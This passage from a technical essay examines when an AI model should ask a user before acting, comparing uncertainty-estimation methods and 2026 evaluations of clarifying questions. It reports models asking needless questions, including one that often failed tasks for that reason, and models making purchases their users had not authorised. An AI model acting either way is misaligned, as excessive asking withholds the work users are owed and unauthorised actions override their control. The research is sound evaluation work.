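The table applies the four methods to the same two trains. The detector measures each train's distance from past trips, using the averages and correlation from the earlier Mahalanobis example. The conformal threshold is again 0.69.

| Method | Afternoon train | Overnight train | What would change the overnight result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior: cautious chance of being chosen | 97% | 93% | A prior deviation of 0.1 for night travel gives 97% |
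| Ensemble: standard deviation of the gap | 1.0 | 1.4 | A penalty on large weights gives 1.0 |
| Detector: distance from past trips | 2.2 | 10.2 | Leaving out the overnight column gives 2.2 |
| Split conformal prediction set | Train | Train | A separate threshold for night trains gives both options |

The builders make the decisions in the last column without any evidence about how this traveller feels about night trains, so any of the four methods can treat the night train as an ordinary trip. When the methods disagree, the pattern of disagreement can help explain why.

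If the detector flags a new feature but the ensemble members agree, the feature may be irrelevant to the traveller, like an unfamiliar airline, or the members may agree because they share an assumption, such as a penalty that sets the overnight weight to zero. The assistant cannot tell these cases apart from the members' scores, so it should ask before buying a non-refundable ticket but could book a refundable one without asking.

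In the opposite case, the detector flags nothing unusual but the ensemble members disagree. The options are then probably familiar, but the person's past choices don't show which one they would prefer. This would happen if every past booking had involved the same trade of €60 for two hours. One question about a different trade could then resolve much of the disagreement.

The posterior can also be narrow where the ensemble is wide. The posterior may come from an approximation that left out the effect of night travel, or the ensemble members' random starts may have been too far apart. Until the builders find out which, the assistant should ask.

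A conformal set containing only one option should not be used to dismiss a warning from another method, because its guarantee holds only on average over all trips. If the set contains both options but the other methods show ample evidence, the traveller is probably undecided.

Agreement among all four methods is weaker evidence than it seems. None would flag the cheap noon train if the model lacked departure times, or a long trip if the model had no record of the person's new child.

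### What an answer is worth

The basic rule gives every mistake the same cost. A more detailed calculation makes the cost depend on how much worse the chosen option is. If g is the reward gap between the candidate and its alternative, and the assistant could learn g exactly by asking, the answer would be worth

E[max(g, 0)] − max(E[g], 0)

The value of asking is the expected reward of choosing after the answer, minus the expected reward of choosing now. Suppose one traveller is known to be indifferent to night trains, so g = 0, while another either loves or hates them, so g is equally likely to be 3 or −3. The model gives each traveller a 50% chance of taking the train. The answer is worth nothing for the indifferent traveller and 1.5 for the other, or €75 at €50 per unit of reward.

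Any error in the posterior carries over into the calculation. For the night train and the €440 flight, the calculated value of an answer is less than 0.001, because the posterior assigns almost no probability to a negative gap. An assistant that used only this calculation would book the train without asking, so it has to apply the rule about support first.

An and colleagues propose that the source of the uncertainty should also determine what an assistant asks. If a prediction rests mainly on other people's habits, the assistant could ask about a general preference, such as whether the user usually wants the blinds closed when the sun reaches the desk. If it knows the user's habits but not the current situation, it could ask whether the user is working at the screen now.

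The same distinction applies to the traveller whose employer paid for half of the trips. Asked whether they generally prefer trains, they would answer "it depends", but asking who is paying this time would settle the booking. So even when past choices look random, it can be worth asking about today's. If choices stay inconsistent despite such questions, An and colleagues suggest that the assistant stop looking for a single preference and either rotate among acceptable options or pick the one that is easiest to reverse.

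They also want assistants to explain whose evidence a suggestion uses. For the traveller with six night-train choices and a population variance of 0.1, data from other people supplied 87% of the precision behind the 31% prediction. The assistant could present the prediction as a guess based on other travellers, which would invite the traveller to correct it.

### Experiments on asking

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this calculation that works in ordinary language. In its method, REVOIR, a language model proposes several guesses at what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each possible question, it simulates the user's possible answers and estimates how much better it could act afterwards. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of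 asking.

One test used simulated cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR received examples of some users' preferences and then served other users. It satisfied 56% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

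In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, the researchers compared a setting where the assistant's first answer was final with one where users could correct it. When corrections became possible, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. If corrections are easy to make, the assistant can learn what a user wants by acting and seeing whether they correct it, which supports a low M for refundable bookings. Language models simulated the users, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

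Simply telling a model to think about uncertainty works less well. *ACCORD* (2026) tested five language models on 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios with simulated users. Requiring the models to state before each step whether they were unsure about a relevant preference gave no consistent benefit. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.810 on the travel tasks without this instruction and 0.816 with it. Llama 3.1 fell from 0.583 to 0.078 because it asked so many questions that it often failed to finish the task. These models are well behind current ones.

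Some preferences in *ACCORD* did not exist until the agent mentioned something relevant, such as a meal included with a flight. The simulated users did not reveal these when asked general questions, and in the shopping tasks the models satisfied at most 30% of them. Similarly, a traveller who has never taken a night train may not yet have a preference about them. The traveller might only guess if asked "Do you like night trains?", but could judge a description of the cabin, the arrival time and the saved hotel bill.

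The user may not have the missing information. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,022 steps in simulated customer-service tasks and found that 89% of the cases concerned facts an agent could look up, such as the state of a reservation. Their method, PROUR, samples several interpretations of the user's goal and predicts the next action under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the agent asks the user. If the action remains uncertain within each interpretation, the agent consults the available tools.

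PROUR labels disagreement between interpretations "aleatoric" and the remaining uncertainty "epistemic". But a question can reduce disagreement about what the user wants, so that disagreement is epistemic in the usual sense, as is uncertainty from missing facts about a reservation. The paper acknowledges that it uses the terms as labels for where to look. An assistant that combined PROUR's rule with an ordinary ensemble could ask about the wrong kind of uncertainty.

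PROUR completed 28% of the tasks, compared with 17% for the same agent without it and 24% for the best earlier method, and took fewer steps than either. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that how long an agent should search before asking depends on the cost of a question. In its example, the agent should ask at once when the cost is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60.

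More history does not necessarily help an agent recognise when to ask. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the phone records of one invented person, with 3,051 events, and 130 incomplete requests such as booking "my usual restaurant". Agents could infer some of the missing details from the records, but only the simulated user knew the others. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, asked for just 44% of the details it could not have known. When one of the smaller models was given the full history instead of none, it got better at inferring habits, but the share of unknowable details it asked for fell from 34% to 21%.

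Requiring Claude Sonnet 5 to look for missing details before starting raised the share of necessary details it asked for from 26% to 85%, and its task success rate from 39% to 54%. But the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%. Measuring only task success would not have shown the increase in unnecessary requests.

### A test for the whole system

To test an assistant that can act or ask, its builders should remove a whole category from a person's record, such as every night train, and test the assistant on those choices. This tests what happens outside the support of the training data. Holding out random choices would be a poor test, because other night trains would remain in the training data. Separately, the builders should fit the assistant to choices made before a certain date and test it on later ones, to see what happens when the person's tastes or circumstances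 change.

For each test, the builders should report the error rate among actions the assistant would have taken without asking, together with the share it would have referred to the person. An assistant that refers everything makes no errors, so the error rate means little alone. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines the two measures into one utility. With costs of 20 and 1, this is equivalent to comparing the assistant with one that always asks. Each correct unasked action saves 1, and each wrong one costs an extra 19, so the average saving per candidate action is

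20 × (share taken without asking) × (0.05 − error rate among them)

Suppose the builders test the assistant on 100 candidate actions for each of three people.

| Person | Referred | Taken without asking | Wrong | Error rate | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 1 | 1.1% | 70 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 40 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 4 | 20% | −60 |
| All three | 110 | 190 | 7 | 3.7% | 50 |

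The pooled error rate is below 5%, yet C would be better off with an assistant that always asked. The builders therefore need separate results for each person, which take a lot of data. Even if the assistant made no errors, they would need to observe 59 independent actions taken without asking to be 95% confident that one person's error rate is below 5%.

Published evaluations cover parts of this test. Doku predicted film ratings for new users, new films and later periods, and measured the error that remained after withholding the least certain predictions. When Doku measured certainty by the number of past ratings, withholding 25% of the predictions reduced the typical error for new users from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. For later periods, withholding 10% reduced it from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035. A user can have many past ratings that are out of date. Withholding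 the predictions on which five models disagreed most worked better for later periods, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001. Doku pooled these results across users, so they do not show which users would have been badly served.

Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, used the purchases of 23,721 wine buyers to predict which kinds of wine each would buy for the first time. This comes close to holding out a category for each person. However, they held out one random day from each week instead of a later period, and their system always made a recommendation, so they did not test when to ask. *iPrefBench* includes ten tasks where recent behaviour differs from older habits, and it counts unnecessary questions, but it covers only one invented person.

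Shimizu and colleagues come closest to testing permission person by person. A simple model trained on 30 to 40 of an annotator's answers predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase, and its median accuracy was 79%, ranging from 61% to 93%. Before language models received the annotator's rules, they made the purchase in 39% to 87% of the cases the annotator had not authorised. This rate is a share of the unauthorised cases, so it differs from the error rate among purchases made without asking.

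The test on a held-out category used only one annotator, who had labelled all 270 cases. A model trained on that person's answers about clothes or hotels was 83% to 91% accurate within the same category but 31% to 32% accurate on the other, about the same as guessing randomly among the three answers. None of these evaluations holds out both a category and a later period for the same real person and then reports how often actions taken without asking were wrong for that person.
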